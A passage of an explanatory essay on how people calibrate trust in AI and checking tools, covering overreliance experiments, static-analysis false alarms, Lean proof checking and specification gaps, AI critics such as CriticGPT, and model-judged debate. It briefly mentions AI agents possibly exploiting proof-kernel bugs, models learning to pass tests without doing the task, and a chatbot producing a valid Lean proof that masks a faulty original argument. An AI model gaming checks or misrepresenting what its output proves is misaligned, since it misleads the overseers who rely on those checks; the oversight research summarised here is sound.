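Experience did not correct the mistake. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had people do two tasks either with or without the chatbot, then let them choose whether to use it for two easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, against 27.7% for the others, and were less likely to agree that such tasks are faster without AI. Two tasks are very little experience, but METR's developers had used AI for many hours and still misjudged how it affected their speed.

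### How sure are people after a compiler's verdict?

No study seems to have measured people's calibration while they work with a compiler, a type checker or a proof assistant. The nearest evidence is about what people do. In Barik and colleagues' eye-tracking study, most participants cleared the `sublist` error with a wrong repair, but the researchers did not report how sure those participants were that it was right.

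When a deterministic tool reports an error, a programmer who was sure that the line was valid learns at once that it is not. Over months, these corrections might teach programmers which of their beliefs about the language to doubt, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition suggest. But once the last error message disappears, a programmer may become too confident in the whole program, as could happen with the version of the age program that prints 411.

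A simple experiment could separate the two effects. Students would be randomly assigned to write short programs with or without a type checker. After each program, they would estimate how likely it was to contain no type errors, and how likely it was to pass a hidden set of tests. If the type checker improved calibration on the first question and worsened it on the second, both predictions would be right. A third group would use a chat assistant, to allow a comparison with conversational feedback.

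### Longer explanations, more trust

Trust in a tool can also be well or badly calibrated. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions with a language model's explanations and asked them to estimate how likely the model's answers were to be right. Most participants had no expert knowledge of the subject. With the models' usual explanations, they were close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC about 0.59, where 0.5 is chance).

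The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. For one of the models, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version stated only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were most confident in an answer after a long explanation, less confident after a short one, and least confident after the bare statement. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

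Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model usually writes its explanation after its answer is set, and fits the explanation to that answer. A wrong answer can therefore come with as fluent an explanation as a right one, so fluency is little help in judging whether an answer is correct.

The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers were more informative than their explanations, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. When the wording of the explanations matched these probabilities, with "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer and "I am sure" for a likely one, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. However, the researchers collected judgements on all the wordings and afterwards selected those where the wording happened to match, so nobody was shown a matched set. Matching the wording also did not help people choose the right answer on multiple-choice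 questions, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a wrong answer with a better one.

The amount of overconfidence in this study does not apply to everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models found hard, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. All of the models are also now old. The effect of length is more likely to last, because it depends on how people read. It gives designers a reason to avoid long feedback besides the time it takes to read.

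### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Participants in that study had to judge the explanations without looking anything up, while a programmer can usually run the code. Whether people check may depend on how much work it takes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues that tested this idea. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance on AI. Vasconcelos noticed that checking the explanations in those studies was typically about as hard as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

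The researchers asked online workers to find the exit of a maze with the help of an AI that sometimes suggested the wrong one. Some workers saw no explanation, and others saw one of several kinds:

- Turn-by-turn directions in words did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, because following them took as much effort as solving the maze.
- A highlighted path that ran into a wall did reduce it, especially in the hardest mazes.
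- A path that changed colour where it hit the wall, which made the mistake even easier to see, reduced it further.

In easy mazes, none of the explanations made a difference, since people could find the exit themselves. A bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance. Both results are consistent with people weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of catching a mistake. On this account, overreliance falls when an explanation makes checking easier or a reward makes catching a mistake more valuable.

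For the age program, mypy's message is like the coloured path because the programmer can confirm it with a single run. A chat reply that describes the cause in three paragraphs may be closer to the turn-by-turn directions, but a reply can also include a test case that takes seconds to run. On this account, the deciding factor is how easily the programmer can find mistakes in the reply.

An experiment on harder judgements supports the same conclusion. In August 2026 the consultancy Okoone described a study in which researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington asked 228 evaluators to screen nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition. The evaluators worked without AI, with only a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it agreed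 with a panel of four experts.

Recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions, but adding a written rationale removed the improvement. Evaluators in both groups followed the model about 75% of the time, while those who never saw its advice agreed with it 54% of the time. Since the rationale didn't raise agreement, it must have removed the improvement by changing which recommendations evaluators followed. Mainly, a written case against an entry led evaluators to reject more entries that the experts would have passed.

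This does not show that unexplained advice is better in general. The evaluators had limited information about each entry, and nobody could yet know which ideas would succeed, so the study had to treat the four experts' opinions as the correct answers. A reader also can't check a rationale for rejecting an idea by running or measuring something. The result is consistent with the maze experiments, where an explanation helped only if it made a mistake easier to see.

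### Unfair criticism from a machine

People may also check a criticism less carefully when they believe it comes from an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 practising teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a recommended score of 5 out of 10. The score was deliberately wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that the score came from a colleague, and the rest that it came from an algorithm. The online learning module *The harsh verdict gets a pass* gives the details.

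When the score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's, which left their final marks 22% further from the deserved mark. When the score was too generous, the label made no measurable difference. Both scores were wrong by three points, so the size of the error can't explain the contrast.

The teachers deferred to the AI even though they thought it less able than a colleague. They rated its ability lower whether its score was harsh or generous, and on average were somewhat unwilling to let AI grade students. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the algorithm seem less incompetent. This may be because people take a severe judgement as a sign of care.

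If the same happens in programming, people could be too ready to believe a chat assistant that reports a nonexistent fault in working code. Students in the Aalto web development course received such hints. But a programmer can often test whether a reported fault is real, while a teacher can only check a score against their own judgement. The experiment also used a number without an explanation, so it doesn't show how people react to criticism that comes with reasons.

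A general warning to distrust AI may not solve the problem. The same module cites a trial by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on AI did not significantly reduce students' overreliance, but did make them ignore correct recommendations more often. It also cites a study by Beck and colleagues in which people who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. Existing scepticism may work differently from the kind taught in a single lesson.

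### Too many false alarms

Developers often make the opposite mistake with static analysis tools, such as type checkers, which look for faults in code without running it. They ignore these tools even though the tools are deterministic and usually point to an exact line. Many of the tools also report patterns that are only likely to be faults, such as a variable that a program sets but never uses. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Brittany Johnson and colleagues interviewed 20 developers. All of them thought such tools were useful in principle, but false alarms and badly presented warnings kept them from using them.

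Ignoring the warnings can be reasonable. If one warning in ten is a real fault and each takes 15 minutes to investigate, a developer spends two and a half hours for every fault found. But the developer may stop reading the warnings altogether and miss the serious ones. Developers are weighing effort against gain, as participants did in the maze experiments, but here it leads them to trust the tool too little.

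*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes a week in May 2009 when hundreds of the company's engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a tool that checks Java programs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were correct but described faults that were not important enough to fix.

Google's later system, Tricorder, therefore used a broader definition of a false alarm, counting a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. A correct warning is a false alarm if nobody understands it, but a mistaken warning doesn't count as one if it still leads someone to improve the code. Google set a 10% limit on effective false positives for checks that comment on code during review. Each comment has a "Not useful" button, and if developers press it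 too often for one check, the Tricorder team switches that check off until the people who wrote it have improved it. Checks that stop a program from compiling must produce essentially no effective false positives.

Google met the limit, with an overall rate just below 5% according to a chapter by Sadowski in the company's book *Software Engineering at Google* (2020). The true rate may be higher, because developers can ignore a warning without pressing the button. Even so, the button gives the people who write each check prompt feedback on whether developers find its warnings worth reading.

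Timing also affected developers' trust. Sadowski and colleagues surveyed developers who had been shown the same kinds of problems at different times. Developers considered 74% of the problems real when the compiler reported them, but only 21% when someone found them in code already in the company's codebase. A fault that has caused no trouble for years may seem unimportant, while a developer still writing the line can fix it at once.

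## What does a passed check guarantee?

A checking tool can mislead people by raising false alarms or by missing real faults. Even a tool that makes neither mistake guarantees only that a program or proof meets its stated rules, and those rules may not express what the author wanted. This limit became a practical problem in autumn 2026, when AI models produced formal proofs faster than mathematicians could read them.

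### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker is sound if everything it accepts is free of the faults it looks for, so an unsound checker misses faults. It is complete if it accepts everything that is free of those faults, so an incomplete checker raises false alarms.

Mypy is incomplete, because it rejects this harmless program:

```python
age = 41
if age > 150:
    print(age + "1")
```

Mypy reports that `+` cannot combine a whole number with text. But 41 is not greater than 150, so Python never reaches the last line and the program finishes without an error. Mypy compares types and doesn't determine which lines will run.

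Its developers could add a rule for this case, but no checker for a language like Python can catch every error, accept every correct program and always finish. Whether a faulty line ever runs can depend on whether an earlier calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all programs. Designers therefore have to choose which mistakes a checker may make. Rust's compiler rejects some safe programs to keep out unsafe ones, while mypy rejects some correct programs and also accepts some faulty ones.

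Mypy is also unsound, because it accepts this faulty program:

```python
import json
age: int = json.loads('"41"')
print(age + 1)
```

The function `json.loads` reads data in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs. Here the data are the characters 41 in quotation marks, so the result is text. Mypy can't determine this in advance, because the type of the result depends on the data, so it gives the result the type `Any`. Because `Any` is compatible with every other type, mypy accepts the programmer's incorrect label `int`. When the program runs, Python stops at the last line with the same `TypeError` as the original age program.

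Even a sound type checker would accept the version of the age program that prints 411, because the bug is not a type error.

### Why a kernel deserves more trust than a test suite

A function that sorts a thousand test lists correctly may fail on the next one, while a formal proof can cover every possible list. In *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created the Lean language, describes how a general-purpose AI model converted zlib, a compression library, from C to Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the model then proved the code correct for every possible input.

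The proof is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it. Most of Lean is a large body of software that helps people write proofs, and any part of it may contain bugs. Subramanian's (2026) lecture notes, *Lean*, attribute its reliability to a small trusted kernel that checks proofs from untrusted sources. For the earlier three-line proof about P and Q, the tactics build this expression:

```lean
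fun hP hPQ => hPQ hP
```

The kernel checks that `hPQ` can be applied to a proof of P, that `hP` is such a proof, and that the result proves Q. The check is the same whether a student, a tactic or a language model wrote the expression. A bug in a tactic can therefore make a valid proof fail, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid one. By contrast, whoever writes a test suite can get any of the expected outputs wrong, as GPT-4o mini did in about a quarter of the test cases it wrote for students.

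Kernels have bugs too, and in August 2026 de Moura published two reports on soundness bugs in Lean's kernel. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding such bugs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command rechecks a proof with all of them, so a false proof would have to exploit a bug in every one to pass.

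One of the new kernels, con-leche, has a formal proof that it is consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself. It checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds, which is fast enough for routine use. The guarantee is still partly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, and a bug in the compiler that built con-leche could still cause a wrong verdict. Lean's developers therefore added a version in another programming language, Rust, because two compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

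When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, appeared in November 2026, mathematicians checked it with con-leche, which Joachim Breitner created with the help of AI. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that people had worried that AI agents might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof. He has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

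### An empty list is in order

Suppose a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. This Lean code meets it:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a function that returns an empty list whatever it receives. The theorem states that no number in the output is larger than a number after it. An empty list contains no numbers, so the theorem is true and Lean accepts the proof. Rechecking the proof with more kernels would not help, because the official kernel checked it correctly. The person who wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

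That requirement is also easy to get wrong. Each of the first three specifications below allows a wrong result for the input [3, 1, 3].

| Specification | Wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [] |
| It is in order and has the same values as the input, ignoring repeats | [1, 3] |
| It also has the same length as the input | [1, 1, 3] |
| It is in order and has each value as many times as the input | None |

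The last specification allows exactly one output for any list of numbers. But it sets no limit on running time, so a function that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would also pass.

A single ordinary test would have caught the function that returns an empty list. Someone who writes [1, 3, 3] as the expected output for [3, 1, 3] has stated what they want in that case, even if they could not state the general rule. Tests and proofs therefore fail in different ways, and it takes little effort to check a specification against a few examples before proving that a program meets it. Tests alone are easier to cheat, and AI models trained against them can learn to pass them without doing the task.

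### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate a statement into Lean. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Here is a careless translation with a complete proof:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) (hn : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime → q.Prime → p + q = n :=
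  ⟨4, 4, fun h4 => absurd h4 (by norm_num)⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exist". A correct translation would require primes p and q that add up to n. This one requires only numbers p and q that add up to n if they are both prime. The proof chooses 4 for both, and since 4 is not prime, there is nothing left to prove. The name `goldbach` has no effect on the check.

A translation can also turn a true theorem into a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. The version in the post is false because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it. People are therefore likely to discover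 such a mistake when they try to prove the statement, whereas a mistake that makes a statement too weak only makes the proof easier.

Even a perfect translation doesn't help if the original wording doesn't capture what people wanted to know. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether the equations can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite. Its official statement, written in 2000, includes a version in which an external force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a highly contrived force. Most experts had wanted to know whether fluids can blow up without one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof settles the Clay problem as stated, but that three mathematicians soon proved its method cannot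 work without the force.

### What a reader still has to inspect

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used.

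According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones had none. An attempt to prove the faulty result in Lean would have exposed the error. But the withdrawals are weak evidence for the value of the code, because all three manuscripts were affected by the same error. More than half of the collection had no code, so that error could easily have occurred in manuscripts without code by chance.

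Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena recommends asking four questions about any Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
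4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

In mid-November, people had not yet answered all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers, although Xena had no reason to expect failures.

The first question can take the most work. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

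Even a correctly stated theorem can depend on very long definitions. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large class of algebraic structures. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm that the statement is correct. Xena considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof makes a mistake like the one with Fermat's Last Theorem very unlikely, but it gives less protection against a statement that is too weak.

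Anyone may rerun the check by compiling the code, but this can require a very powerful computer that few people have. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines. The Xena blogger's own machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third question guards against hidden assumptions. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and add any statement as an axiom, which needs no proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reader can find both. The reader can answer the fourth question by running the additional kernels.

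Most of the problems found in a small audit came under the first question. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website with AI-written pages applied the questions to the 26 Lean files behind its claims. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. Two files also failed to compile under the newest version of Lean until the site repaired them, so repeating a check may require the original version of the software. AI agents compared the pages with the code, so the audit may have missed other mismatches.

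A matching statement still doesn't show that the proof written in ordinary language is right. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot had to turn this proof into Lean code that compiles, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A person who knew only that the code compiled might conclude that the original proof was sound.

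The chatbot met its goal, because an AI system that has to produce working Lean code can stop as soon as Lean accepts any proof of the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. The researchers accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong. The difference matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's estimate, because the Lean code doesn't establish it.

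### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

A person can be right to believe a theorem without understanding it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By Friedman's standard, mathematicians don't know that a result is true until they have studied it and convinced themselves.

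DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object more strongly. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians accept a theorem through a social process in which they read, criticize and generalize its proof, then use it in their own work. They call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" because it overwhelms the limited attention for this process. Their objection is strongest for the papers without Lean code, where readers have to find the errors themselves. A kernel can do much of that search, but someone still has to work out why the theorem is true and what else the idea could be used to prove.

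When people write a formal proof themselves, they may gain both certainty and understanding, as Peter Scholze did from the Liquid Tensor Experiment. A model can now give them the certainty without the understanding. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has responded by asking for separate evidence of understanding. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* notes that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organizers worry about too many submissions and about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

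For the 2027 conference, STOC requires every listed author to be human and limits each to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors may use AI but must disclose substantive use. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties they overcame. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a listed author must give the talk and be visible in the recording. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as the conference received in each of the two previous years.

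The video is an imperfect check on understanding. Authors may use AI to organize the talk and prepare the slides, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording with a question, so an author could rehearse a convincing talk about a proof they don't understand. A live conversation would be harder to fake but would take more of the reviewers' time. An author can also understand an argument and explain it clearly without noticing a sign error in it. Under the rules, the video cannot correct an error or supply a missing proof, so reviewers still have to check the paper.

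## Do AI critics help people find faults in AI work?

Like STOC's reviewers, people who train and supervise AI systems have to judge work that a model can produce quickly but a person may need days to check. Most AI output, such as a summary, a research plan or a program without a specification, cannot be checked by anything like Lean's kernel. Developers still train models partly on people's ratings, so training can reward faults that the raters overlook. An AI critic points out possible faults, which a person then has to confirm or reject.

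In experiments, AI critics have helped people notice more faults, but the critics also report faults that don't exist. When an AI system offers an answer or verdict, people tend to do better if it is right and sometimes do worse if it is wrong. In one study, showing people only the evidence avoided this harm, but it stopped helping once they had more practice. People were the judges in all these experiments except those on debate, where models judged other models.

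### Planted flaws and inserted bugs

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports experiments in which people looked for flaws in summaries of short texts, some with the help of eight critiques of each summary by a language model. With critiques, people found 50% more flaws in summaries that a model had written. In other summaries, a person had planted an important but subtle flaw, which people spotted 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them. Even with critiques, then, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. These flaws are the better test because the researchers knew in advance what there was to find.

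The models also seemed to detect flaws they did not report. They were better at recognizing that an answer was flawed than at explaining why in a critique, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. Evaluating a summary took a person only about ten minutes, so the task was easy compared with much of the work people may have to oversee.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to quote parts of a program and comment on what was wrong with each. To obtain programs with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code, and the researchers asked them to choose bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

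Contractors from the same pool then reviewed altered programs without AI help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. The contractors had chosen bugs that were hard for a model to find, so the choice of bugs is unlikely to explain the models' lead. McAleese and colleagues attribute it mainly to the people's shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred the model's critique to a person's in 63% of cases.

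CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. The researchers could adjust how many problems it reported, but the settings that caught more real bugs also produced more false alarms. Type checkers have a similar trade-off.

Some contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. The edited critiques covered many more of the serious problems than critiques by people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they contained fewer invented faults but were no more complete. People therefore seem to have contributed mainly by removing invented faults, though they did not remove all of them.

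McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the critic's effect on people, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted criticism too easily, as the Greek teachers did with harsh scores labelled as an AI's.

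The programs in this study were short, and current models are much more capable than CriticGPT, so the study is better evidence of what people can add to an AI critic's work than of how many bugs a critic can now catch.

### Verdicts, explanations and evidence

An AI system can also help a human judge by supplying its verdict, its reasons or the evidence it found. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared these forms of help. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker did the same task by splitting each sentence into claims, searching the web, quoting passages, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence.

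The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right about only 60.5%, less often than people. The researchers therefore tested the forms of help on these sentences, giving each form to a different group of about 70 people. In the table, "higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from people without help.

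| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (higher) | Lower |
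| Two opposing verdicts, each with evidence and reasoning | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences. The full explanation with a verdict helped people most where the AI was right but made them less accurate where it was wrong, so it had no clear benefit overall. People can easily copy a verdict, but they have to decide for themselves what a quotation implies. The quotations may also have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, so the result doesn't show that people can resist misleading evidence.

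The benefit disappeared as people gained practice. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 hard sentences, quoted evidence no longer made a clear difference, and the full explanation with a verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than working alone did. The expertise reversal effect predicts this pattern.

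The study's best overall accuracy, 91.3%, came from having the AI rate the sentences it was more confident about and people with quoted evidence rate the other 280. Accuracy was 89.3% when people without help rated those 280, and 87.7% for the AI alone. Practice may also explain part of the two-point gain from quoted evidence, because the people who saw it took part later and some may already have practised in the earlier experiments.

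Two later studies tested whether showing people possible answers helps them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. People gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, their improvement was small and could have been due to chance.

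*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a loss in those cases. In the study, 416 raters judged 3,957 items, including possibly unsafe plans by AI agents and conversations in which a model might be lying. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters. One form of help showed raters up to three possible answers from a Claude Sonnet model, in random order and with short reasons. In the other, a Gemini model split the task into smaller questions and answered those it was confident about.

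| Accuracy of people's answers | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Items that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With AI help, people corrected fewer of the models' mistakes, but their accuracy on items the models got right rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden the drop in corrections. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini.

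Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change. Raters with Sonnet's help do seem to have been drawn to its top-ranked answer, though they couldn't see the ranking. On a lie-detection test, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right answer.

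### More research and more confidence

People might catch more errors if they had more time. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions online. The questions concerned law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first saw GPT-4's answer and its argument, and knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list for one Lojban translation included a suggestion to look up the words for crying and screaming.

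People with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who copied them all would have done at least as well as people who spent about 16 hours on research. After the research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that at least one of the six research questions in the list was likely to point a non-expert towards the truth. Often fewer than half were likely to, so people had to work out which questions were worth following up.

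In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people question GPT-3.5 in a chat. Each person answered four questions, three of which the model had originally answered correctly. People were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards, which was below the model's 75%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made no clear difference overall, but people who had read them did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

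Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. They suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest. That strategy stops working once the chatbot can answer every question the person can. They add that their own results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about whether better methods could work.

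People checking the work of AI agents can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their judgements, but it did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

A model's confidence can also affect how much effort people put into checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had 1,501 American adults fact-check 30 statements each. Next to each statement, participants saw a calibrated GPT-4o estimate of how likely it was to be true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model rated it certain to be true than when the estimate was 50%.

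However, they did not always follow the model, and on statements where it was fairly confident, they would have been right more often if they had. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. On statements where the model gave even odds, people were right about 62% of the time, so their own judgement helped where the model was least certain.

These people trusted the model too little, while Jain and colleagues' raters trusted it too much. Both can happen because people in both studies had trouble telling when the AI was right. If they follow it more, they benefit more when it is right but also accept more of its mistakes.

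From a 2024 experiment, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that accuracy was highest when the model judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest. Showing people the model's estimates for the remaining statements raised accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, they estimate that the best division of work between people and the model would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. The statements came from Wikipedia, though, and the model may do less well on work that has no such reference.

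### When the judge is a model

In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides. Researchers hope this will help a judge who could not have solved the problem alone, because the judge only has to check the point in dispute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with models in every role. One copy of a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions that the first copy had defended without a critic.

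The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. The researchers' scoring gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not do well by accepting everything. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and recorded how often it had done its own checking.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking: without critic, with critic |
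|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairs, mostly by making the judge accept fewer wrong solutions. The changes in the other two could easily be due to chance. The benefit also depended on the instructions, falling from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the researchers gave the larger Qwen judge a simpler prompt.

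Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later replies 94% to 99% of the time.

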